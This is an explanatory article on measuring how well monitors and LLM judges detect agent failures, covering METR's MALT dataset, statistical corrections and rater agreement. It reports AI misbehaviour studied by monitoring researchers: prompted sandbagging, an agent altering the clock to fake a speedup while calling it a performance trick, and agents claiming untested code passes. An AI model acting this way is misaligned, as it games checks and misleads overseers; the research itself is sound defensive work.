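Because of its instructions, Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was "supposed to" sabotage the task, which would have revealed which runs were sabotaged. METR had another model change such phrases to "I want to", and had it edit the reasoning from every run so that the editing wouldn't distinguish the two groups. A check of 100 edited runs found no mistakes.

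METR then gave the trajectories to several monitors, each a language model that scored runs from 0 to 10. It estimated its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of benign runs, so it compared the monitors at that false-alarm rate. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

The reward-hacking examples are natural and the sandbagging examples are mostly prompted, so these figures compare two different behaviours as well as natural and prompted failures. They don't show that natural failures are easier to catch. A fair comparison would need natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour, which METR couldn't get. Prompting models to reward hack didn't work very well, and METR found no natural examples of most types of sandbagging. MALT is useful for testing a monitor on agent runs, but not for measuring how far results on constructed failures carry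 over to natural ones.

The 87% figure may also be too high for natural reward hacking as a whole, because the dataset contains only hacks that METR's searches or reviewers noticed. Even some obvious hacks escaped the monitors. In one run, an agent asked to speed up some code altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. In a code comment, the agent described this as a performance trick. The monitor, o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers.

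METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic, while the natural ones are few, not very varied, and include no severe sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made the monitors noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, partly because some of the behaviours appear only in that reasoning. An agent that chose to underperform without being told to might not write its plan down. For these reasons, METR considers good results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The monitors were 2025 models with prompts METR had made little effort to improve, so a newer monitor might catch more, though it wouldn't make the examples more realistic.

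### Why real failures are harder to catch

Part of the explanation may be that a planted fault is usually the only one in its run. If someone swaps one operator in a working module, the altered line may clash with the code around it, whereas a model that has misunderstood the specification writes a whole module that fits its misunderstanding. Mahmud suggests an explanation of this kind for the gap between real and planted bugs, but hasn't tested it.

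In the running example, the fixture is a tidy run with one test command removed. In a real run, the agent might start the suite, hit a time limit, run a few of the tests separately, edit the code again and report 60 steps later that everything passes. The log contains many test commands, and the detector has to detect that none of them justifies the claim.

Visible signs of editing, such as a tool result that no longer matches the request, also make planted faults easier to catch, but they can't explain the whole gap. Venkat and Anjali had the model rewrite its answer after each change to a query, and the gap was still large.

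Fixtures also contain only the failures that somebody thought of. Venkat and Anjali describe a government organisation that asked their system how many pounds of water it had used each year. The system added up figures from storage reports, which record the weight of products that contain water. This was the wrong quantity, even though the tables existed, every number in the answer appeared in the results, and repeated attempts made the same choice. An expert at the organisation had to explain that "usage" meant the water contained in products it had issued. Nobody without that knowledge would have planted this error, and checking the tables and numbers could not have caught it.

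Finally, real failures come in different proportions. A detector's overall sensitivity is an average of its sensitivity to each form of the failure, weighted by how common that form is:

overall sensitivity = (share of form 1 × sensitivity to form 1) + (share of form 2 × sensitivity to form 2) + …

Panthi and Abdelfattah's detection rates are 83% for structured values and 22% for plausible text. If these were the only two forms of failure, the detector would catch 77% of failures when structured values made up 90% of them, and 28% when they made up 10%. Its overall score on a set of fixtures therefore depends on how many of each form the team happened to write, even if its detection rate for each form stays the same.

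In an extreme example, the coded rules in the text-to-SQL system caught every planted error of the kind they check for, but GPT-5.1 rarely makes those errors on clean benchmark databases. On the second benchmark, the researchers compared a simple score, based on how often five attempts at a question agreed, with a version that added coded and judge-based checks. The added checks removed 157 correct answers and 9 wrong ones from the group that users would see without a warning, and did not lead the system to withhold any more wrong answers.

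### What can narrow the gap

Some causes are fairly easy to reduce. Replaying a run leaves fewer signs of editing than patching its log. Putting the acceptable runs through the same editor, as METR did, makes the remaining signs less informative. A team can also plant faults in long runs that contain failed commands and changes of plan, but it then has to check the labels more carefully.

The person who writes the fixtures should ideally not know how the detector works. In a small team, one person could write the detector while another reads incident reports and turns them into faults. Dividing the work this way will probably lower the detector's score, as it did for Panthi and Abdelfattah, but the lower score is more useful. The fixtures will still cover only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

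If a team reports its results separately for each form of failure and later learns from real runs how common each form is, it can put those shares into the formula above. The new estimate will still be too high if the detector misses real examples of a form more often than planted ones.

A team that already has a few real failures can copy Mahmud's design and construct a matching failure on each of the same tasks. Suppose it has 12 real failures, and the detector catches 6 of them and 11 of the constructed versions. This is a good reason to distrust the constructed failures, but it is weak statistical evidence that they are easier to catch. In the strongest case, the verdicts differ on only five pairs, and the detector catches the constructed version in all five. If the two kinds were equally easy to catch, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

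Making planted errors resemble the errors that models really make doesn't guarantee that results will carry over. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on worked solutions containing planted mistakes, to teach them to notice and correct their own. For multiplication, they based the planted mistakes on ones that such models make. Given 10,000 attempts per mistake, their software exactly reproduced 99% of a sample of mistakes by a version of gemma-3 trained only on correct solutions. Yet after training on the planted mistakes, gemma-3 recognised 83% of new planted mistakes but only 20% of the other version's mistakes.

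Wu and colleagues argue that a model's natural mistakes depend on their context, and that planting errors at random doesn't reproduce this dependence. They studied small models learning to correct themselves, so the result may not apply to a large model judging another agent's run. But it suggests that fixtures can be unrealistic even when each planted error looks real on its own.

Unlabelled real traffic can put an upper limit on how often a detector raises false alarms. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their detector on 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, with no planted failures, and it flagged 0.80% of them. They didn't check every alarm, but even if all of them were false, they affected only 0.80% of the responses. The same data can't show how many faulty responses the detector missed.

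Neither these remedies nor more fixtures can show how common each form of failure is or reveal forms nobody has imagined. Someone has to read real runs for that, including some the detector didn't flag.

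## What does comparison with human judgement add, and how is it done?

People who read real runs find failures that nobody thought to put in a fixture. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Reviewers found that the agent could lose track of which order a customer meant, for example when the customer asked the price of a flat white, asked two questions about caffeine and then said "just confirm my order." The agent's built-in judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and half of the 30 failure patterns reviewers confirmed fell outside all three.

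Real runs also contain boundary cases. In the running example, an agent might run the suite, find that 47 of 48 tests pass, decide that the one failure is unrelated to its change, and report that "all relevant tests pass." Anyone writing fixtures would probably leave this run out because its label is debatable. But such runs will occur when the detector is in use, and someone has to decide how it should handle them.

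Finally, only real runs can show what the detector's error rates will be in use, because they contain each form of the failure and each kind of acceptable behaviour in its natural proportion. But the result also depends on how the team chose the runs to label, what the raters knew and what the team did with the labels.

### Choosing and labelling the runs

The team should decide how many runs to label and how to draw them, and write this down, before it has any results. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how thoroughly tests exercise an agent's instructions, plans its sample size rather than using whatever runs are convenient. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of agents that do each other favours, drew 50 of 400 runs at random and then one task from each. Two tasks from the same run might go right or wrong together, so they would give less information than two independent cases.

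The raters should then label the runs without seeing the detector's verdicts. For *The Helpful Agent Problem*, two researchers separately labelled all 50 tasks from the raw transcripts and settled their disagreements without consulting the judge's labels. If two raters disagree on 10 runs in 100 and use the detector's verdict to break each tie, the detector is counted as correct on all 10, even where it is wrong.

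Raters should label what the team will count. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses judges that combine several decisions into one label, so its raters checked the final label. In the running example, a detector might ask one model whether the agent claimed that the tests passed and another whether the agent ran them. Raters who checked only those answers could find them nearly always right and miss a bug in the code that flags every run where the agent either made the claim or didn't run the tests, instead of only runs where both are true.

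That study used four human raters and two language models, and it reports the judge's agreement with each group separately. Reporting them separately is sensible because a language-model rater may make the same mistakes as the judge.

### Tuning on one part and measuring on the other

After a team tunes its detector's prompt on a set of labelled runs, the detector's score on those runs will probably be too high, partly because of luck. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 20 failing runs, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%, with errors independent of the others'. About half the time, the best of the ten will catch at least 19 of the 20 failures, and the team will report a sensitivity of 95% or more.

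The usual remedy is to split the labelled runs. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a practical guide to checking judges, suggests about 100 runs for each failure mode, half of them failing, all labelled by an expert in the subject. It puts 10–20% of the runs in a training set, 40–45% in a development set and the rest in a test set. The training runs can be used as examples in the judge's prompt. The team revises the judge until its sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90% on the development set, then runs it once on the test set. Runs from the same task should all go in the same set, because otherwise the team may tune the prompt to details that also appear in the test set.

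A test part of this size contains about 20 failing runs, which can be enough to reveal a bad detector but not to establish that a detector is good. If the detector catches 18 of the 20, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 68% to 99%. Finding 50 failing runs may also take a targeted search, which shouldn't rely on the detector, for the reasons given earlier.

*Skill Coverage* has two people label the sample to check that they can apply the definitions consistently. The researchers then compare the judge's labels with theirs, and only afterwards freeze the prompt, the format of the evidence and the meaning of each label. The comparison works as a final test only if nobody changes the prompt in response to it. Otherwise, the team needs new runs for the final measurement.

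The team should publish all four counts from the final comparison, because overall agreement can hide a poorly measured error rate. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge agreed with people on whether web agents' answers were correct in 48 of 50 cases.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 6 | 1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 1 | 42 |

The judge reached 96% agreement, but one that called every answer incorrect would have reached 86%. The study provides good evidence that the judge rejects wrong answers, since it rejected 42 of 43. It accepted 6 of the 7 correct answers, and with so few, the 95% interval for the rate at which it accepts correct answers runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

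### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibrating a judge against human labels means comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same runs, to improve the judge or measure its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way when it calls a set of human-labelled examples a calibration dataset.

Calibration can also mean that a judge's probabilities match how often the failure occurs, so that about 70% of the runs to which it gives a 70% chance of failure contain the failure. A judge can have one kind of calibration without the other. A coded rule that answers only yes or no has no probabilities to calibrate, but a team can still measure its sensitivity and specificity. If 5% of runs contain the failure, a judge that gives every run a 5% chance of failure has calibrated probabilities but is useless for finding failures.

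When a failure becomes rarer, the old probabilities will be too high, but sensitivity and specificity can stay the same, so they remain useful for the next calculation.

### From the flag rate to the failure rate

Suppose a detector flags 4% of an agent's runs. This doesn't mean that 4% of the runs contain the failure, because some flags are false alarms and some failures go unflagged. The flag rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

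flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for prevalence then gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

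The formula makes sense only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which means the detector flags a larger share of failing runs than of acceptable ones.

Suppose the detector's specificity is 98%, and it caught 90% of the failures on fixtures but catches only 40% on real runs. The table shows what each catch rate implies for 10,000 runs, of which the detector flagged 400.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
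|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (fixtures) | 0.98 | 2.3% | 204 | 23 | 196 |
| 0.40 (real failures) | 0.98 | 5.3% | 210 | 316 | 190 |
| Either | 0.96 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 400 |

A team that uses the fixture score will conclude that 2.3% of runs contain the failure and that the detector missed 23 of them. The true figures are 5.3% and 316. The gap between 0.90 and 0.40 is hypothetical but plausible. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 88% of inserted early stops and 46% of the agent's own failures.

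When failures are rare, the estimate depends even more on specificity. At a specificity of 96%, false alarms alone would account for all 400 flags, so the estimated prevalence falls to zero. At 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong, perhaps only by chance. Telling these cases apart takes many labels. If the detector correctly leaves 196 of 200 acceptable runs unflagged, the 95% interval for its specificity is about 95.0% to 99.5%. Even if we knew its sensitivity was exactly 0.40, the prevalence could be anything from zero to about 9%.

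### Why fixture scores don't belong in the formula

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled runs as on the runs whose failure rate the team wants to know. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets, but acknowledge that it can fail if length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge. Fixtures may differ from real runs in all of these ways, and they contain different proportions of each form of the failure, so using the same judge and prompt doesn't ensure that the assumption holds.

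Failures don't need to be as common in the labelled runs as in ordinary traffic. A team can label 50 failing and 50 acceptable runs even if only 5% of all runs fail, because it calculates sensitivity from the first group and specificity from the second. But the failing runs have to resemble failures in general. If the team found them through customer complaints, it will probably have too many obvious ones.

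### How uncertain is the corrected figure?

The uncertainty comes from three samples: the runs that only the detector has judged, the labelled acceptable runs and the labelled failing runs. Lee and colleagues combine them in one variance formula:

variance ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flag rate among n unlabelled runs, π is the estimated prevalence, Se is the sensitivity measured on m₁ failing runs, and Sp is the specificity measured on m₀ acceptable runs. The 95% interval also includes slight adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

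In the example, suppose the team measured a sensitivity of 0.40 on 50 failing runs and a specificity of 0.98 on 500 acceptable ones. The interval for prevalence is then about 1.2% to 8.7%. Judging more unlabelled runs would barely narrow this interval, because they contribute only 7% of the variance, while the acceptable runs contribute 73%. If the team labelled 2,000 acceptable runs and the specificity stayed the same, the interval would narrow to about 2.8% to 7.9%. An equal split between failing and acceptable runs, as in the skills.sh guide, is therefore inefficient for estimating how common a rare failure is.

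It may be better to leave the detector out of this estimate. If people labelled 550 runs drawn at random and found the failure in 29, the interval would be about 3.6% to 7.5%. That is about half as wide as the corrected interval from the same number of labels, and the team wouldn't have to search for 50 failing runs.

Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a detector's estimate is more precise than using human labels alone, assuming that the detector can judge an unlimited number of runs. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, human labels alone are always more precise. Even at 95% each, human labels alone are more precise when prevalence is below about 6%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and found that human labels alone would have been more precise than any of them, though the strongest judges,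 such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone.

If the labelled runs are a random sample, a team can also estimate the failure rate with prediction-powered inference. This method starts with the detector's flag rate on all runs and adds the difference between the human failure rate and the flag rate in the labelled sample. Suppose the detector flags 4.0% of all runs and 3.8% of the labelled sample, and people find the failure in 5.0% of the labelled sample. The estimate is then 4.0 + (5.0 − 3.8), or 5.2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

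The method requires a random sample, though. With a sample of 50 failing and 50 acceptable runs, people would find the failure in 50% of the runs and the detector would flag about 21%, so the method would estimate a prevalence of 33%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give about 5.3%.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the detector's weight, so a useless detector gets almost none and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example of 550 random runs, adding the detector's verdicts this way would narrow the interval by only about a tenth. A detector that catches 40% of failures can still find hundreds of failing runs that people would otherwise never read, but it does little to make an estimate of the total number more precise.

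### Weak judges and comparisons between agents

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The closer J is to zero, the more the formula magnifies errors in the flag rate. If the flag rate is wrong by one percentage point, the estimated prevalence is wrong by 1.1 points when J is 0.88, 2.6 points when J is 0.38 and 10 points when J is 0.10.

The problem is worse when a team compares two agents but measures the judge's error rates on only one of them, because one agent's mistakes may be easier for the judge to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answering exam questions. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table shows the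 estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a worse result than no correction, and nothing in the narrow interval indicated that the sign was wrong. The PPI++ estimate had the correct sign, but its interval still excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J and its interval. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared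 correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

These judges marked single answers to exam questions, and judges of agent runs may have a higher or lower J. But the same problem can arise when a developer upgrades an agent. If the new version makes subtler mistakes, the detector will flag fewer runs, and applying the old sensitivity will exaggerate the improvement. The developer can detect this only with labels on runs from the new version.

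### A reported failure rate of zero

Zhang and colleagues tested a deployed agent with generated conversations rather than ordinary customer traffic. Their software varied the scenario, the language (English or Mandarin) and the length (five to nine customer turns). An analyst read the conversations and tool calls, and recorded a problem only if it recurred. In the largest batch, one reviewer proposed 147 problems and another tried to refute them, leaving 85 confirmed.

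In one batch, the automated checks caught 2 of the 9 patterns that people had found, or 22%. In the batch of 100 conversations where the gate flagged nothing, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Pooling patterns across batches gives a sensitivity of about 18%, which gives the paper its title, *Catching One in Five*. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for 2 out of 9 runs from 6% to 55%, and because the batches count different things, since one pattern can cover many defects. The generated conversations also over-represent failures that develop over several turns, which the gate is worst at catching.

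The figure describes the whole pipeline, not the language model's ability to notice problems. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and none caused the gate to fail a conversation. Nobody measured how many of the notes were correct, so we can't tell how well the judge would have done if it had been connected to the gate.

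A team that received only the gate's report would see a failure rate of 0%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix that figure. A detector that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero whether 1% or 90% of runs contain the failure. A zero is informative only if the team knows from other evidence that the detector catches some failures. If a detector known to catch 20% of failures flagged none of 100 random runs, the 95% interval for its flag rate would extend to about 3.6%, so prevalence could be as high as 18%. For this gate, the interval for the share of defects caught runs from 0% to 14%. Because that interval includes zero, the gate's report puts no upper limit on prevalence.

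The correction works for a detector that flags something, although its inputs may be poor. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate with a sensitivity of about 0.2 flagged 10% of conversations, the true failure rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and on where specificity falls between 95% and 100%. They present this only as an illustration, since they didn't measure specificity and they calculated sensitivity over patterns instead of individual conversations.

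Human reviewers also missed defects. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the reviewers overlooked defects that the gate also missed, the gate's true sensitivity is even lower than estimated.

### What judge errors do to rankings and success rates

More accurate judges generally produce more reliable evaluations, but two judges with similar accuracy can still distort the results in opposite directions. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, using agents that operate Android phones. They collected 931 runs by four models on tasks from six benchmarks. Two to four of their nine annotators independently marked each run as a success or a failure. The annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average and settled disagreements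 by discussion. They counted 52.8% of the runs as successes.

The researchers then tested 30 judges, combining six methods with five language models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. To measure the effect on evaluations, they treated each model on each benchmark as a separate agent, 24 in all, and compared each agent's success rate according to the judge with its rate according to people. The table shows five of the judges. The success rates in the fourth column are calculated from the published precision and recall. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge put the agents in the same order as people did.

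| Judge | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Success rate according to judge | Average error per agent (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 96.3% | 58% | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| A3 final-state, Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% | 84.7% | 53% | 5.9 | 0.94 |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 98.2% | 71% | 17.3 | 0.92 |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 39% | 14.8 | 0.69 |
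| A3 essential-states, GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 63.8% | 37% | 15.9 | 0.90 |

The SPA-Bench judge and the A3 essential-states judge are about equally accurate, but the first gives a success rate of 71% because it accepts about 40% of failed runs, and the second gives 37% because it rejects more than a third of successful ones. The A3 final-state judge makes both kinds of mistake about equally often, so they largely cancel out, and its success rates are slightly closer to the human ones than those of the most accurate judge. The cancellation depends on the mix of successful and failed runs. If nearly all runs were failures, the judge would wrongly accept far more runs than it wrongly rejected.

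A judge can also rank agents well while getting their success rates wrong. The SPA-Bench judge overestimates agents' success rates in general, so most agents keep roughly the same rank. But Wang, Gu and colleagues report that differences between judges could move an agent by up to 13 positions. Across the 30 judges, higher accuracy usually meant a better ranking (correlation 0.89) and smaller errors in the success rates (correlation −0.77). Precision, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, had no relation to ranking quality.

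The ranking results are probably better than most teams should expect. Human raters put the agents' success rates between 14% and 89%, so many pairs were easy to rank. Two versions of the same agent might differ by only three points, which is less than the average error of every judge in the study.

Comparison with people also showed what kinds of run the judges got wrong. The researchers collected runs that at least four of the five methods from earlier benchmarks had misjudged. With Qwen, 71 of these 78 runs were failures that the judges had accepted. Often the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as choosing the nearest car park. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 runs were successes that the judges had rejected. In 12 of the 48, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had completed the task earlier in the run. A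 team can turn such cases into near misses for its next set of fixtures.

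## How much should human raters agree before their labels are used?

The annotators in Wang, Gu and colleagues' study of phone agents agreed 88.4% of the time. That is a good result because about half of the runs were successes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed only about half the time. The same figure would be poor for a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. Two raters who each flagged a random 2% would agree on 96% of the runs, because both would leave nearly everything unflagged.

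Researchers usually report agreement corrected for chance and compare it with a threshold such as 0.6 or 0.8. These thresholds are conventions with little justification. A team learns more from the agreement on each failure mode, measured on real runs, and the counts used to calculate it.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

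κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging. When the only answers are yes and no,

pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that the two raters flag. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse.

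Suppose two raters check 200 runs for agents that claim to have passed tests they never ran, and the raters disagree on six. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Rare failure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the run | 4 | 97 |
| Only the first rater flags it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second rater flags it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither rater flags it | 190 | 97 |
| Observed agreement | 97% | 97% |
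| Agreement expected by chance | 93.2% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.94 |

In the first sample, each rater flags 7 of 200 runs (3.5%). Chance agreement is 0.035² + 0.965², or 0.932, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56. In the second sample, each rater flags half of the runs, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.970 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.94.

The lower figure, a kappa of 0.56, is also very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and it would rise to 0.65 if one rater changed a single answer to match the other's yes.

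### Kappa falls when failures are rare

When one answer is much more common than the other, raters can agree on nearly every case and still get a low kappa. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem for medical researchers in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990).

Kappa can fall as failures become rarer, even if the raters stay equally accurate. Suppose each of two raters catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable runs, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa is 0.80 if half of the runs contain a failure, 0.57 if 2% do, and 0.28 if 0.5% do.

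The lower figures reflect real disagreement about which runs failed. Of the ten runs that at least one rater flagged in the rare-failure sample above, both raters flagged only four. That is a concern for anyone who wants to use the positive labels, and the 97% agreement hides it. In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately. Agreement on positives is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positive labels from both raters, here 8 of 14, or 57%. Agreement on negatives is 98%. In the common-failure sample, both figures are 97%.

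Agreement on a balanced set of fixtures is not a substitute for agreement on real runs. If half of the fixtures contain the failure, kappa will be higher than the same raters would get on ordinary traffic. The fixtures also leave out most of the debatable cases. *Time to REFLECT*, for example, reports a kappa of 0.86 from people checking deliberately edited runs. This is good evidence about those labels but only weakly indicates how much the same people would agree on natural failures.

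With more than two raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of raters and estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement. It can handle ordered or numerical scales and missing labels, so it suits projects where each rater reads only some of the runs. Both are 0.56 on the rare-failure sample, so neither removes the effect of prevalence.

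The effect also appears when a failure is very common. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators to label 536 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.9% of the time on whether the agents had violated a constraint of the task, and 86.2% of the time on whether they had left a problem, such as a failed tool call, unresolved. Yet Fleiss' kappa was slightly lower for constraint violations (0.70) than for unresolved problems (0.72). In the final labels, 82% of the runs violated a constraint and 54% had an unresolved problem. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on constraint violations and 51% on unresolved problems.

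When one rater never uses a label, kappa is exactly 0, however rarely the other rater uses it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) defined 18 kinds of failure for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a study of agents on dozens of benchmarks. One panel of annotators never applied three of the labels, "Insufficient Web Research", "Premature Termination" and "Wrong Output Location", so kappa was 0 for each. A kappa of 0 could mean that the other panel applied a label carelessly or that this panel missed a rare failure, and only rereading the runs can settle which.

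### Where the thresholds come from

The most widely used scale for interpreting kappa comes from J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). On this scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Landis and Koch offered these terms to help discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and didn't base them on the harm that wrong labels would do.

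Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for analysing the content of texts, set a stricter standard. He recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. He too regarded these limits as customary rather than proven, and advised researchers to choose a cut-off based on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do.

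A value of 0.56 is therefore "moderate" on one scale and unusable on the other. The raters in the earlier example catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable runs, but their agreement would be rated "substantial", "moderate" or "fair" depending only on how common the failure was. A fixed threshold would reject the labels for rare failures most often, even when the raters were just as careful.

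Researchers also adjust the boundaries. Shi and colleagues kept failure types with a kappa of at least 0.5. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts "moderate" at 0.40 but describes a result of 0.398 as moderate. The difference is unimportant, which is a reason not to base the decision to use a label on the adjective.

### Agreement in recent studies of agents

Sun and colleagues studied conversations in which two agents each held half the information needed to solve a puzzle. Four experts read 100 conversations and answered four yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether every claim came from information one of the agents had.

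*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that carry out scientific research from the first idea to the written report. It defined 45 failure patterns, and three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified descriptions of failures from GitHub and research papers, so its raters did not read whole trajectories.

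| Study | Raters and sample | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 3 experts, 50 runs | 0.85 overall in the fifth round |
| Li and colleagues | 2 people, 230 failure descriptions | About 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot; 0.61 to 0.79 in a later check |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 experts, 100 conversations | Claims grounded: 0.40; partner asked for facts: 0.65; both views combined: 0.69; answer rechecked: 0.57 |
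| Luan and colleagues | 3 people, 536 failed runs | Constraint violated: 0.70; stalled or repeated work: 0.37; problem left unresolved: 0.72; plan and action inconsistent: 0.69 |
| Shi and colleagues | 2 panels of 3 people, 182 failed runs | 0.66 overall; at least 0.5 for 12 of 18 failure types |

The row for Shi and colleagues follows their appendix. Their main text describes two annotators and 200 runs instead.

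Luan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues report agreement for each label separately, so a team can use their figures to judge a single failure mode. The average of Luan and colleagues' four values, about 0.62, would hide how little their raters agreed on when an agent had stalled. Li and colleagues report agreement on different aspects of a failure, such as who was responsible (0.71 on GitHub reports) or which of 65 types it belonged to (0.65), but not on individual types. Fei and colleagues warn that agreement varied across their taxonomy and that reasoning failures were harder to label than failures that left evidence in a file, but they don't give separate figures.

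Pooling can hide a weak label, and it can also produce a high kappa when raters agree no more often than chance on each label. Suppose two raters each independently flag one failure in a random 90% of runs and another in a random 10%. They agree on 82% of the runs for each failure, exactly what chance would produce, so both kappas are 0. If all the answers are pooled, half of them are yes, expected agreement drops to 50%, and kappa becomes 0.64. The raters appear to agree substantially only because both flag the first failure more often than the second.

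This example doesn't show that a pooled agreement figure of 0.66 or 0.85 is meaningless, because real raters aren't guessing. But a team that wants a detector for one failure mode needs the agreement figure for that mode.

### Agreement, imitation and accuracy

Agreement between raters measures how consistently people apply a definition, while agreement between a detector and the raters measures how well the detector reproduces their labels. Sensitivity and specificity show whether the detector is right only if the labels are right. Reports often conflate these measures, although a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

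Shi and colleagues' failure type "Unverified Claim" is close to the running example. It means that the agent declared the task done without a substantive check, even though one was available. The two panels reached the threshold of 0.5 on this label, but the language-model judge built from the same definition did not. It applied the label about a tenth as often as it should have.

Sun and colleagues found the reverse. On whether every claim was grounded, agreement was only 0.398 among the four experts but 0.707 between the judge and their majority vote. Human agreement isn't a ceiling for the detector, because a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual experts. Suppose half of the correct answers are yes and each expert errs independently 18% of the time. Any two experts will then have a kappa of about 0.40. The majority of four, with ties broken by a coin toss, will be right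 about 91% of the time, and a judge that is right 93% of the time will have a kappa of about 0.71 with that majority.

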